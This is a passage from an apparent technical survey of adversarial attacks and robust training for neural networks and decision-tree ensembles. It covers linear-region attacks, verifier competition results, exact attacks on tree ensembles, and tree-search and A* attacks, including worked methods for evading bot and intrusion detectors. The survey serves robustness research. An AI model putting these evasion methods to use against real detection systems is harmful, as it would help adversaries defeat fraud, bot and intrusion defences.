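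Most of the gain came from neighbourhood search. On MNIST B, beam search broke 4 images when it chose regions at random and 6 when the verifier guided it. Adding diving to the guided search raised the number to 10, and adding neighbourhood search instead raised it to 31. The verifier's guidance helped more on MNIST A, where it doubled the successes from 8 to 16. Neighbourhood search added another 4 there, and diving added none. Starting from the near misses of a gradient-based search was evidently more useful than searching from scratch, at least on the larger network.

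### Searching one linear region at a time

An attacker can also use the linear pieces without building a tree. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, look for the smallest change that fools the network, measured by L2 distance, which is the ordinary straight-line distance between two images. Like the Boundary Attack, theirs starts from an image that the network already gets wrong and works its way back towards the original:

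1. Take the nearest training image from one of the classes the network considers most likely after the correct one. Search along the line between it and the original for a misclassified point close to the original.
2. Pick a random point near the best adversarial example so far, usually very near. With the setting used for MNIST, half of these points lie within a 64th of the current distance to the original.
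3. Run the network to read off the activation pattern. If the attack has already examined this pattern, pick another point.
4. Within the region that has this pattern, solve for the point closest to the original that the network gets wrong.
5. Keep the result if it is closer than the previous best.

On the three-unit network, with $x=0$ as the original input, the attack could start at $x=-1$. The margin is $1.8+2x$ in the region from −1 to −0.5, so step 4 goes directly to the boundary at $x=-0.9$.

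Step 4 is a quadratic program, and solving it was the bottleneck. An earlier version of the attack could handle networks with up to 10,000 units. Croce and colleagues wrote a solver for graphics processors that was about a thousand times faster, which let them attack networks with more than 2.8 million units. The solver never stores the full list of conditions that define a region, since forward and backward passes through the network give it the products it needs. The attack therefore uses derivatives, but to describe a linear piece exactly rather than to choose a direction for a small step. The solver also abandons a region once it can show that the region contains no better adversarial example than the current best, much as branch and bound prunes.

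They attacked 500 MNIST images, checking up to 500 regions from each of five starting points. The table compares the result with PGD and with the Carlini–Wagner attack, a gradient attack that also looks for the smallest change:

| Network's training | L2 distance allowed | PGD, one start | PGD, 10,000 restarts | Carlini–Wagner | Linear regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.0 | 10.6% | 2.8% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
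| PGD in the L-infinity ball | 1.5 | 88.6% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 25.8% |
| PGD in the L-infinity ball | 2.0 | 81.2% | 53.6% | 64.4% | 3.2% |
| PGD within an L2 distance | 2.5 | 46.8% | 36.6% | 46.4% | 41.6% |

The figures are accuracies, so lower means a stronger attack. The network trained in the L-infinity ball looked fairly robust to L2 changes even after 10,000 restarts of PGD, but it was hardly more robust than an ordinary network. This is unintentional gradient masking. When networks were trained and tested on the same type of change, as in the last row, PGD with many restarts was the better attack. On CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner was slightly stronger on average. The linear-region attack is most valuable as a safeguard, because it came within five points of the best attack on every network, while each of the others was at least 50 points behind on at least one.

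### The reach of verifiers in 2026

A yearly competition measures the progress of exact methods. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports on 13 verifiers and 3,373 tasks in the main track. Each task consists of a network, a property to prove, such as robustness around one image, and a time limit. α,β-CROWN won again on total score, settling 3,164 tasks (94%) with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Two researchers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

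The networks ranged from aircraft controllers with five inputs to an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN completed all 18 proofs for the classifier, though some of those tasks let the attacker change only one pixel. Transformers are still difficult. On two vision transformers with two or three layers and changes of 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 tasks.

One entrant, SuperSimple, shows how much of this requires branching. It looks for counterexamples with PGD, then computes bounds once without splitting anything.

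| Tasks | Number | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples, α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples, SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 139 | 47 | 38 |
| Sentence classifiers | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 662 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 200 | 127 | 33 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet classifiers | 200 | 139 | 38 | 35 |
| SoundnessBench | 60 | 14 | 45 | 0 |

On the CIFAR-100 networks, SuperSimple found every counterexample that the winner found, but it proved none of the 127 safe cases. So for most of these tasks, branch and bound was needed more for proofs than for attacks. In SoundnessBench, however, the designers hid counterexamples where PGD was unlikely to find them. PGD found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39, though we can't tell from the results which part of each verifier found them.

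Verifiers also have bugs. The judges counted one wrong answer from α,β-CROWN, and 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Rounding can invalidate a proof too, because the proof may assume exact arithmetic while the network runs with limited precision. One long-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is to produce proofs that a separate program could check.

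### Training with exact search, or with bounds

BaB-Attack is far too slow to run at every training step. If 6% of MNIST's 60,000 training images were hard, as on MNIST B's test set, and each search took 167 seconds, one pass over the hard images would take about a week. At the same success rate, it would yield around 190 new adversarial examples, all found against weights that training would then change. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the attack in adversarial training but leave this to future work. Generating the examples offline would be the way to try it that takes the least compute.

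Certified training avoids the search altogether. The program computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole allowed set, usually by interval arithmetic, and calculates the loss from this bound as if it were the model's actual margin. The bound depends on the weights through ordinary additions, multiplications and ReLUs, so a backward pass gives the gradient for the weight update. PGD can underestimate the worst loss, while a bound can only overestimate it. For the three-unit network, with the loss $\log(1+e^{-\text{margin}})$:

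| Basis for the loss | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from $x=0$ | 0.2 | 0.598 |
| The true worst case | −0.2 | 0.798 |
| Interval bound on the whole set | −1.0 | 1.313 |

If the loss in the last row is low enough, the model is guaranteed to be right everywhere in the allowed set. But the bound may be much too pessimistic, and training the network to satisfy it reduces accuracy.

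The networks of Zhang and colleagues show both effects. One CIFAR-10 network with certified training had no hard inputs at 2/255, so its robust accuracy was exactly 50.15%. Three networks with the same layers, trained wholly or partly on adversarial examples, had between 151 and 914 hard inputs. But they were more accurate on unaltered images, scoring 65.6% to 74.2%, compared with 60.9% for the network with certified training.

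Newer methods mix the two kinds of loss. One of them, MTL-IBP, takes a weighted average of the loss on an adversarial example and the loss from the interval bound. In the example above, a weight of 0.28 on the bound would give exactly the true worst loss. One set of tasks in VNN-COMP 2026 came from six classifiers trained this way. α,β-CROWN had examined all 10,000 test images for each of them, with up to 1,000 seconds per image:

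| Data and $\varepsilon$ | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

At 8/255, the true robust accuracy of the standard network must lie between 35.49% and 36.83%. The best adversarially trained model mentioned earlier keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. That figure is only an upper bound, but it would have to be almost 40 points too high for the certified network to be more robust. At 2/255, it isn't clear which CIFAR-10 network is more robust. Fewer images were proved robust for the wide one, but its robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%. The undecided cases for all six networks took about 35 days of computing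 time.

Branch and bound is now also used in training small control systems. CT-BaB combines it with certified training, splitting the input set into smaller regions during training to tighten the bounds. In the competition, tools tried to prove that a drone with a controller trained by CT-BaB returns to a stable state. α,β-CROWN settled all 80 tasks, proving 68 and finding counterexamples for 12. Another tool set, cersyve, trains safety certificates for controllers and includes a stage guided by a verifier. These networks have only two to six inputs, so their whole input space can be divided into small regions, which is infeasible for the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image.

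## Decision-tree ensembles: exact attacks and hardened training

Decision trees explicitly divide their inputs into regions, whereas a neural network has to be analysed to find such regions. A tree compares one feature of the input with a threshold, follows the matching branch, and repeats this until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. A tree ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees and predicts one class if the total is positive and the other if it isn't. Random forests grow their trees independently on random samples of the data, while boosted ensembles grow them in sequence, each new tree reducing the errors that remain. Both are popular for tabular data, including in fraud and malware detection.

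Gradient attacks don't work on decision-tree ensembles because the trees' total output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold. Gradients can't improve the thresholds during training either, because shifting a threshold slightly usually moves no training example to the other branch. Training programs instead try many thresholds on every feature and keep the best. Both steps of adversarial training, finding adversarial examples and training on them, therefore need methods that don't use gradients.

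### Choosing a box

Suppose an ensemble has two trees and two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The sum of the trees' outputs is the margin, and the model is correct when the margin is positive.

- Tree 1 gives 2 if $x_1$ is below 0.6. Otherwise it gives 1 if $x_2$ is below 0.5, and −3 if it isn't.
- Tree 2 gives 1 if $x_2$ is below 0.5. Otherwise it gives −4 if $x_1$ is below 0.2, and 1 if it isn't.

The thresholds cut the input space into six boxes, and the margin is constant within each. The last column shows how far the attacker must move the more heavily changed feature to get there from the input (0.5, 0.4):

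| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Margin | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Below 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | Below 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.6 or more | Below 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Below 0.2 | 0.5 or more | 2 | −4 | −2 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.5 or more | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 or more | 0.5 or more | −3 | 1 | −2 | 0.1 |

The model is wrong in two boxes, and the nearest point in either box is (0.6, 0.5). To find the nearest adversarial example, the attacker therefore has to choose a box and then move to its closest point. The attacker can't choose each tree's leaf separately, because some leaves can't be reached by the same input. The lowest leaves add up to −7, but one requires $x_1$ to be at least 0.6 and the other requires it to be below 0.2.

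Six boxes are easy to list, but one threshold for each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image would create $2^{784}$ boxes, a number with 237 digits.

### The exact attack

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, wrote the choice of box as a mixed-integer program. For the example, let $p_1$, $p_2$ and $q$ be 1 if $x_1<0.2$, $x_1<0.6$ and $x_2<0.5$ respectively, and 0 otherwise. Let $a_1,a_2,a_3$ mark which leaf of tree 1 is active and $b_1,b_2,b_3$ do the same for tree 2, in the order in which the leaves appear above. The program minimises the distance $d$ under these conditions:

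$$p_1\le p_2$$
$$a_1+a_2+a_3=1,\quad a_1=p_2,\quad a_2\le q,\quad a_3\le 1-q$$
$$b_1+b_2+b_3=1,\quad b_1=q,\quad b_2\le p_1,\quad b_3\le 1-p_1$$
$$2a_1+a_2-3a_3+b_1-4b_2+b_3\le 0$$
$$0.3\,p_1+0.1(1-p_2)\le d,\qquad 0.1(1-q)\le d$$

The first line holds because any number below 0.2 is also below 0.6. The next two make each tree's active leaf agree with the comparisons, the fourth requires the model to be wrong, and the last measures the L-infinity distance. The solution has all three comparisons false and $d=0.1$. A solver finds this solution by branch and bound, and needs to branch only on the comparisons because they determine the leaves.

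Other distances require changing only the program's objective. For instance, to count changed features, the program minimises $p_1+(1-p_2)+(1-q)$. An attacker can also add constraints that the data must satisfy, such as requiring exactly one of several yes-or-no features to be on.

No method is likely to be fast on every ensemble. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even deciding whether some input gives a positive total is NP-complete, by turning a logic puzzle into trees. The puzzle is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a whole list of conditions such as "A or not B or C". Each condition becomes a tree. In a puzzle with 13 conditions, each tree gives 1 if the values satisfy its condition and −13 if they don't, so one failure makes the total negative.

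The solver could handle ensembles from ordinary training. Kantchelian and colleagues trained several kinds of model to tell handwritten 2s from 6s, then attacked 100 test images that every model classified correctly. The boosted ensemble had 1,000 trees and a 0.25% error rate, and the random forest had 80 trees and a 0.20% error rate. Both were about as accurate as the best of the other models, but they were the easiest to fool under all four distance measures tested. The comparison with a neural network and a support vector machine is uneven, because the gradient attacks on those may have missed smaller changes that would have fooled them. But the tree ensembles were also easier to fool than three models built from linear classifiers, for which the solver gave exact results.

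### Symbolic prediction and adversarial boosting

The exact attack is too slow to generate millions of training examples, so Kantchelian and colleagues also designed a greedy attack that changes as few features as possible. At each step it makes the single-feature change that lowers the margin most, and stops when the model misclassifies the input.

Trying every such change naively would mean running the whole ensemble once for each threshold. A boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees with 15 comparisons each has up to 15,000 thresholds, so one step could require evaluating 15 million trees. Symbolic prediction goes through each tree only once. It follows both branches of every comparison but abandons a path once it would require changing a second feature. At each leaf it reaches, it records which feature must change, to what range, and how much the tree's output would change. Adding up these records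 across the trees gives the best change.

From (0.5, 0.4) in the example, the search skips the leaves worth −3 and −4, which both require two changes. The best single change is to raise $x_1$ to 0.6, which lowers the margin from 3 to 2. The leaf worth −3 is now one change away, and raising $x_2$ to 0.5 brings the margin to −2. The search depended on the first change lowering the margin. If the leaf worth 1 in tree 1 had been worth 2, no single change would have done so, even though the adversarial example would still have existed.

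Adversarial boosting uses this attack before growing each new tree. The program alters all 11,876 training images to fool the current ensemble, changing at most 28 pixels in each, and adds the results to the originals with their correct labels. It fits the next tree to both sets. Over 1,000 rounds, training used more than 11 million adversarial examples, with fewer than 24,000 images in use at any time. The trees had to be deeper, with six levels of comparisons instead of four, but the error rate fell slightly, to 0.20%.

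The hardened ensemble resisted attacks that change few pixels better than any other model in the comparison. It was weaker than the original ensemble when measured by the other three distances, which account for how much the pixels change. The exact attack had not finished on the hardened model after a day, so the researchers reported the smallest changes found within an hour. Smaller ones may exist, which makes the gain uncertain but not the losses, since the solver found changes smaller than those needed to fool the original ensemble.

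One likely reason is that the training attack could change a pixel by any amount but could not make small changes to many pixels. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) suggests another. Boosting never revises earlier trees, whereas a neural network can adjust all its weights to each new adversarial example. The first trees, grown when there were few adversarial examples to learn from, may therefore remain the ensemble's weak point.

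### The worst case of a single split

Chen, Zhang and colleagues therefore trained every tree to be robust from the start. Ordinary training scores a split by how well it separates the classes, while their method scores it by how well it still separates them after an attacker has moved training examples across the threshold.

This worst case is much easier to find than an attack on a finished ensemble. A split involves only one feature, so only examples within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold on that feature can cross it. Twenty such examples can be assigned to the two sides in $2^{20}$ (about a million) ways, but the score depends only on how many examples of each class are on each side. With ten examples from each class, there are only 11 × 11 = 121 possible combinations of counts.

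Even this short list is unnecessary for Gini impurity, a common score. The impurity of a group with class shares $s$ and $1-s$ is $1-s^2-(1-s)^2$. It is 0 if the group contains one class and 0.5 if the classes are equally common. A split's score is the average impurity of its two sides, weighted by their size, and lower is better. Suppose a node holds ten harmless and ten malicious records, and only the malicious ones can move. Split A has four malicious records within reach of its threshold, all on the right, and split B has none.

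| Split | Left: harmless, malicious | Right: harmless, malicious | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before the attack | 8, 1 | 2, 9 | 0.25 |
| A, after the attack | 8, 5 | 2, 5 | 0.45 |
| B, before and after | 7, 2 | 3, 8 | 0.37 |

Ordinary training picks A, and robust training picks B. The attacker does the most damage when both sides have the same mix of classes, because the split then gives no information. For A, that would take seven moves, but only four records are within reach. Impurity rises steadily up to the seventh move, so the worst case is to move all four. *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2020) derives a formula for the ideal number of moves, including when both classes can move. Its program, GROOT, rounds the result to whole records, so it needs no search at any split.

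Chen, Zhang and colleagues use the same principle for single trees but a rougher rule for boosted trees, whose scores are more complicated. They compute the score of a split in four cases: no points move, all points within reach of the split move left, all of them move right, or all of them switch sides. They then use the worst of the four scores to approximate the true worst case.

They tested this rule on telling 2s from 6s, again with 1,000 trees. The average smallest L-infinity change that fooled the ensemble, found by the exact attack, rose from 0.064 to 0.315 on a scale from 0 to 1, while accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 99.7%. The effect on accuracy varied with the data. On a set of RNA sequences, the average smallest change rose from 0.034 to 0.054 and accuracy dropped from 96.5% to 88.0%. On diabetes records, the average smallest change rose from 0.047 to 0.114 and accuracy improved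 from 77.3% to 78.6%.

These tests also show the value of an exact attack. A search that used only the model's final answers estimated the average change needed to fool the ordinary ensemble for 2s and 6s at 0.168, more than two and a half times the true minimum.

### Different costs for different features

An L-infinity ball sets the same limit on changes to every feature, but a spammer can register another domain name more cheaply than rent another server. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) set separate limits for raising and lowering each feature, according to how costly the change would be. Their worst-case rule goes one by one through the examples that an attacker could move across a threshold and puts each on whichever side makes the split worse. This found a worse case than the four-case rule in at least 88% of the splits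 evaluated on each of four datasets.

They applied the method to links posted on Twitter, using features of the chain of redirections behind each link. An exact attack found the changes with the lowest total cost, and that cost was 10.6 times as high for their best model as for an ordinary one. The researchers based the costs on their own ranking of the features, so the figure is only as realistic as that ranking.

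Some of the other robustness gains are less useful than they look, because a model that nearly always predicts the same class is hard to fool but of little use. Under an ordinary L-infinity limit, fooling one random forest took changes almost four times as large as before. Its accuracy was 92%, but always predicting the more common class would have scored 90.5%.

### When a later split changes the attack

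Finding the worst case at each split doesn't give the worst case for the whole tree. The training algorithm decides where the attacker would send each example before growing the rest of the tree, and later splits can make another route more damaging. *TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with seven records whose correct values are −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2, using the sum of squared errors as the loss. The first three records belong on the left of a split, but the attacker can push the record with value 0 to the right.

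| Tree | Left leaf | Right leaf or leaves | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One split, ordinary training | −1 | 2 | 5.00 |
| One split, robust training | −1.5 | 1.6 | 3.70 |
| Right side split again | −1.5 | 1 and 2 | 3.75 |
| Right side split again, with Treant's constraint | −1.5 | 1.5 and 2 | 3.00 |

The third tree has an extra split but a higher loss. The new leaf predicts 1 for the record whose true value is 0, a squared error of 1, so the attacker now does better by leaving the record on the left, where the squared error is 2.25. Treant, the training program of Calzavara and colleagues, prevents this by requiring that the route it assumed the attacker would take remain at least as damaging as the alternative. The new leaf must then predict at least 1.5, and the loss falls to 3.00.

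For each split, Treant computes a worst-case loss by taking the larger of the two possible losses for every record that could fall on either side, then finds the leaf values that minimise the total. This problem is convex, so a standard optimiser can solve it without trying every assignment of those records.

In the experiments, the attacker has a budget and a list of permitted edits, each of which uses up a set amount of it. For data on credit-card defaults, one edit lowers a recent bill by 4,000 Taiwan dollars. The researchers measured the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. At the largest budget, a forest of Treant trees scored 0.744, adversarial boosting 0.622 and the method of Chen, Zhang and colleagues 0.613.

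Adversarial boosting did better here than the first results on digits suggested. Calzavara and colleagues replaced its greedy attack with an exhaustive search over the permitted edits, and the resulting method beat the four-case method at every budget on two of three datasets. Fixed early trees evidently don't prevent adversarial boosting from working well when the training attack matches the test attack.

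### Where the best results stand

The worst case of an ensemble is easy to compute if every tree has just one split. The ensemble's output is then a sum of step functions, one per feature, so the attacker can push each feature to its worst value without affecting the others. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, use this independence to compute the exact worst loss during training, in time that grows slightly faster than the number of trees. For deeper trees, they minimise an upper bound on the worst loss instead. Their deeper trees reached 87.5% robust accuracy on MNIST at $\varepsilon=0.3$, but only 25.3% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The certified network in the previous section had at least 35.49% on CIFAR-10, so trees are a poor choice for photographs.

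On tables, a recent comparison favours simple robust splits. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, tuned eight methods on six datasets and measured robust accuracy with the exact attack. They aimed for changes that would break about a tenth of an ordinary forest's correct answers, though on the fraud data the changes broke far more. The table gives median results for payment fraud and for the Ionosphere data, a set of 351 radar readings:

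| Method | Fraud: unaltered / attacked | Training time | Ionosphere: unaltered / attacked | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 77% / 10% | 0.3 s | 92% / 83% | 0.2 s |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 76% / 3% | 2.2 s | 85% / 80% | 0.2 s |
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues, forest | 76% / 73% | 2.2 s | 94% / 88% | 0.3 s |
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues, boosted | 74% / 41% | 3.1 s | 91% / 80% | 0.3 s |
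| GROOT forest | 77% / 76% | 2.5 s | 94% / 92% | 0.5 s |
| Treant forest | Did not finish | | 91% / 88% | 2,905 s |
| Andriushchenko and Hein, one-split trees | 78% / 78% | 2,823 s | 92% / 90% | 36 s |

GROOT came within two percentage points of the best robust accuracy on both datasets and trained in seconds. The one-split trees were as robust overall but took far longer to train. The choice of method hardly matters on easier data. For example, when predicting incomes from census records, an ordinary forest kept 84% accuracy under attack, and no method exceeded 85%.

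Testing a tree ensemble's robustness now takes longer than training it. Robust splitting needs no search, but measuring the robustness of the finished ensemble still does. Gerlach and colleagues found that the exact attack's running time grew steeply with both the number and the depth of the trees. GROOT forests took 10 to 100 times longer to test than to train. Tuning a model for robustness requires repeating that test for every setting.

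One way to avoid this problem is to train only ensembles that are easy to test. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) introduces large-spread ensembles, in which thresholds on the same feature in different trees differ by more than twice the largest change the attacker can make to that feature. A change to one feature can then affect at most one tree, so a program can attack the trees separately and combine the results in polynomial time. The restriction reduces accuracy somewhat. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends the idea to boosted trees and reports that testing them is up to two orders of magnitude faster than with existing verifiers.

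Adding examples from a general search attack is simpler but has given weaker results. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports retraining boosted trees for security data once, with added Square Attack examples equal in number to a quarter of the training set. Accuracy on unaltered data barely changed. When the retrained model was attacked again, its accuracy was 32% for changes of up to 0.167 and 7% at 0.3, the size used in training. This was still better than the original model, whose accuracy had collapsed under attack.

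Some ensembles need no hardening against the attacker they face. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) applied the exact attack to an ordinary random forest and boosted ensemble that detect network intrusions. The attacker could alter 42 of the 82 features, typically by a factor of up to about two. The solver proved that each model would still detect at least 99.8% of the malicious connections tested, and at least 98.8% when the changes could be up to about fivefold. Zaro suspects that many splits use features the attacker can't control, such as the server's replies, but has not checked this.

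## Monte Carlo tree search and A* over sequences of edits

Many attacks change an input in steps, and one step may be useless until another follows it. The greedy attack on tree ensembles can get stuck for this reason. An attacker can avoid the problem by searching over whole sequences of edits.

The possible sequences of edits form a tree in which the root is the original input, each branch is one edit, and each leaf is a finished candidate. With 36 possible edits at every step, there are more than 60 million sequences of five edits, so the attacker can explore only part of the tree. Monte Carlo tree search uses random trials to decide where to look, while A* uses a lower bound on the cost of the edits still needed.

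### Select, expand, simulate, update

Monte Carlo tree search comes from game-playing programs. It suits games for which nobody can write a good formula for judging an unfinished position, as *Minibal* (2026) explains, because it plays the position out at random instead. In an attack, the unfinished position is a partly edited input. The search repeats four steps:

1. **Select.** Follow branches down from the root to a node that has no branches yet, favouring those that look promising or have had few visits.
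2. **Expand.** Add the inputs that are one edit away from this node.
3. **Simulate.** From a new input, make random edits until the model errs or the total change exceeds the limit.
4. **Update.** Record the result at every node on the way back to the root, and raise each node's visit count by one.

The usual selection rule is the upper confidence bound. Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, look for the smallest change that fools an image classifier, and give each branch the weight

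$$v=\frac{d}{\bar r}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}}$$

Here $d$ is the largest change allowed, and $\bar r$ is the average size of the change at the end of the simulations below this branch. The branch has had $n$ visits and its parent $N$. The first term favours branches that led to small changes, and the second favours branches that the search has neglected. With $d=10$ and $N=10$, three branches might compare as follows:

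| Branch | Visits | Average change | First term | Second term | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 2.50 | 0.88 | 3.38 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 2.00 | 1.24 | 3.24 |
| C | 1 | 8 | 1.25 | 2.15 | 3.40 |

C has the worst average but the highest weight, because the search has tried it only once. If the next simulation below C fools the model with a change of 2, C's weight rises to 3.55. If the simulation reaches the limit of 10 without fooling the model, C's weight drops to 2.66 and A then has the highest weight. Most versions pick the branch with the highest weight. Wu and colleagues pick at random in proportion to the weights, which here would give all three branches nearly equal chances.

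The search is guaranteed to find the best sequence only once it has built the whole tree. Wu and colleagues estimate that this tree has roughly $1000^{20}$ nodes for small images such as those in CIFAR-10.

### Attacking an image as a game

*Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) treats the attack as a two-player game. The first player chooses a feature of the image, such as a dark spot. The second chooses a pixel near it and sets the pixel to its lowest or highest value. The reward is one divided by the total size of the change. In the experiments the players cooperate, so the game splits one very large choice into two smaller ones. The features come from SIFT, an image-processing method that uses no neural network, so the attacker needs only the classifier's outputs.

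With one minute per image, the search changed an average of 14.1 values in MNIST images and 9 in CIFAR-10 images. The Carlini–Wagner gradient attack needed 8.5 values on MNIST and 5.8 pixels on CIFAR-10, where each pixel has three values. JSMA, an older gradient attack, needed at least 17 values on MNIST and at least 20 on CIFAR-10. The comparison doesn't include an attack that makes the same moves without a tree, so it doesn't show how much the tree contributes.

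Wicker and colleagues needed very little searching to fool the network that won a competition for recognising traffic lights. They changed an average of 4.85 of an image's 37,632 values and took about 0.3 seconds per image. They could also make the network report a green light for all 500 test images that it had not already classified as green.

Wu and colleagues added a version in which the first player works against the second by choosing the part of the image where the network is hardest to fool. They divided a CIFAR-10 image of a ship into ten parts. At an L2 distance above 1.75, the second player could fool the network whichever part the first player chose.

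### A* and the cheapest sequence

A* keeps a list of partly edited inputs. It scores each one by adding the cost of the edits so far to an estimate of the remaining cost, and it always extends the input with the lowest score. If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost, the first adversarial example to reach the top of the list has the lowest cost of any.

Suppose a detector flags an account as automated when the account's score is positive, and one account has a score of 4. Edit X lowers the score by 3 and has a cost of 2. Edit Y lowers it by 1 and has a cost of 1. No edit lowers the score by more than 1.5 per unit of cost, so the remaining cost is at least the current score divided by 1.5.

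| Edits so far | Cost so far | Score | Least remaining cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| X | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| Y | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| X, then X | 4 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| X, then Y | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

A* extends X before Y because its total is lower. X followed by Y then fools the detector with a total of 3. No other sequence on the list has a lower total, so A* can stop without trying any sequence that starts with Y.

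Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, ran A* against a detector that identified automated Twitter accounts with 88% accuracy. Each edit moved a feature, such as the account's age or number of replies, into the next of 20 ranges, or changed whether the account had used a certain app. The exact minimum number of these edits needed for a detected account to pass as human averaged 2.2, or 3.9 to pass with at least 75% confidence. A* examined up to 32 times fewer accounts than a search that didn't use a lower limit on the number of edits still needed.

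The guarantee depended on the detector being linear. For a linear score $f(x)$ with weights $w$, the lower limit is

$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_*}$$

where $\|w\|_*$ is the most that the score can change per unit of cost, 1.5 in the example. The formula requires knowing the weights, and the cost of an edit has to equal the distance between the inputs before and after it. For a non-linear model, the attacker would need a verifier to compute a lower limit for each input on the list, which takes far more computation. Kulynych and colleagues instead estimated the limit from the gradient for one non-linear detector. A* still found the cheapest edits every time, but without a guarantee, because the estimate can be too high.

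Simpler searches did about as well on the Twitter detector. Hill climbing, which keeps only the best input at each step, found the minimum-cost edits for every account in the basic attack. When the goal was 75% confidence, the cost of its edits was at most 1.2 times the minimum. Multiplying the lower limit by five made A* about a thousand times faster, and it still found the minimum-cost edits in the basic attack. A* is therefore more useful for measuring robustness exactly than for producing adversarial examples.

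### Bounding the smallest change to an image

Wu and colleagues combined the two searches to measure the robustness of image classifiers. Any adversarial example that Monte Carlo tree search finds is an upper bound on the size of the smallest successful change, while A* raises a lower bound. For its lower limit, A* needs to know how fast the classifier's output can change. Wu and colleagues assume a Lipschitz condition for the probability $N_c(x)$ that the classifier gives to each class $c$:

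$$|N_c(x')-N_c(x)|\le h_c\,\|x'-x\|$$

If the top two classes have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and neither can change by more than 0.5 per unit of distance, they can't swap places within a distance of 0.6.

A* changes pixel values in steps of a fixed size $\tau$, so its grid of images has gaps, as the grid of rotations did. Wu and colleagues prove that the grid is sufficient if every image $x$ on it satisfies

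$$D\le\frac{2\,g(x)}{\max_{c\neq y}(h_y+h_c)}$$

where $D$ is the diagonal of a grid cell, $y$ is the classifier's answer for $x$, and $g(x)$ is the gap between its top two probabilities. The smallest successful change on the grid is then at most $D/2$ larger than the true smallest change.

This condition implies that the classifier's answer stays the same within $D/2$ of every grid image. The areas around neighbouring grid images overlap, so the answer must be the same everywhere, apart from exact ties between classes. The condition can therefore hold throughout an allowed set only if the set contains no adversarial example. It can prove that a set is safe, but when an adversarial example exists, it can't limit the error in the estimated size of the smallest successful change.

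Like any full grid over pixels, this one is far too large to search. For MNIST and L2 distance, $D$ is $28\tau$. Even if the gap were 0.6 at every grid image and both constants were 0.5, $\tau$ could be at most 0.043, so each of the 784 pixels would have about 24 possible values.

In practice the two bounds stayed far apart. For one MNIST image, Monte Carlo tree search found an adversarial example at an L2 distance of 2.84, while A* had ruled out adversarial examples only up to a distance of 0.012. A single A* iteration took minutes at first and could take hours as the tree grew.

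Wu and colleagues got a much better attack by giving up the guarantee and inflating the lower limit. They compared it with other attacks on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset:

| Attack | MNIST: pixels changed | Time per image | CIFAR-10: pixels changed | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* with an inflated limit | 6.1 | 4.1 s | 2.9 | 5.1 s |
| Carlini–Wagner | 7.1 | 17.1 s | 3.5 | 15.6 s |
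| Wicker and colleagues' tree search | 28.0 | 12.4 s | 9.2 | 26.3 s |

The search method may not explain the whole difference between the first and last rows, because the A* attack grouped pixels by how strongly they affect the network's output, while the older attack relied on SIFT. Another method, L0-TRE, changed slightly fewer pixels on CIFAR-10 than A* did (2.6) and took only a quarter of a second.

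### Disguising the author of a program

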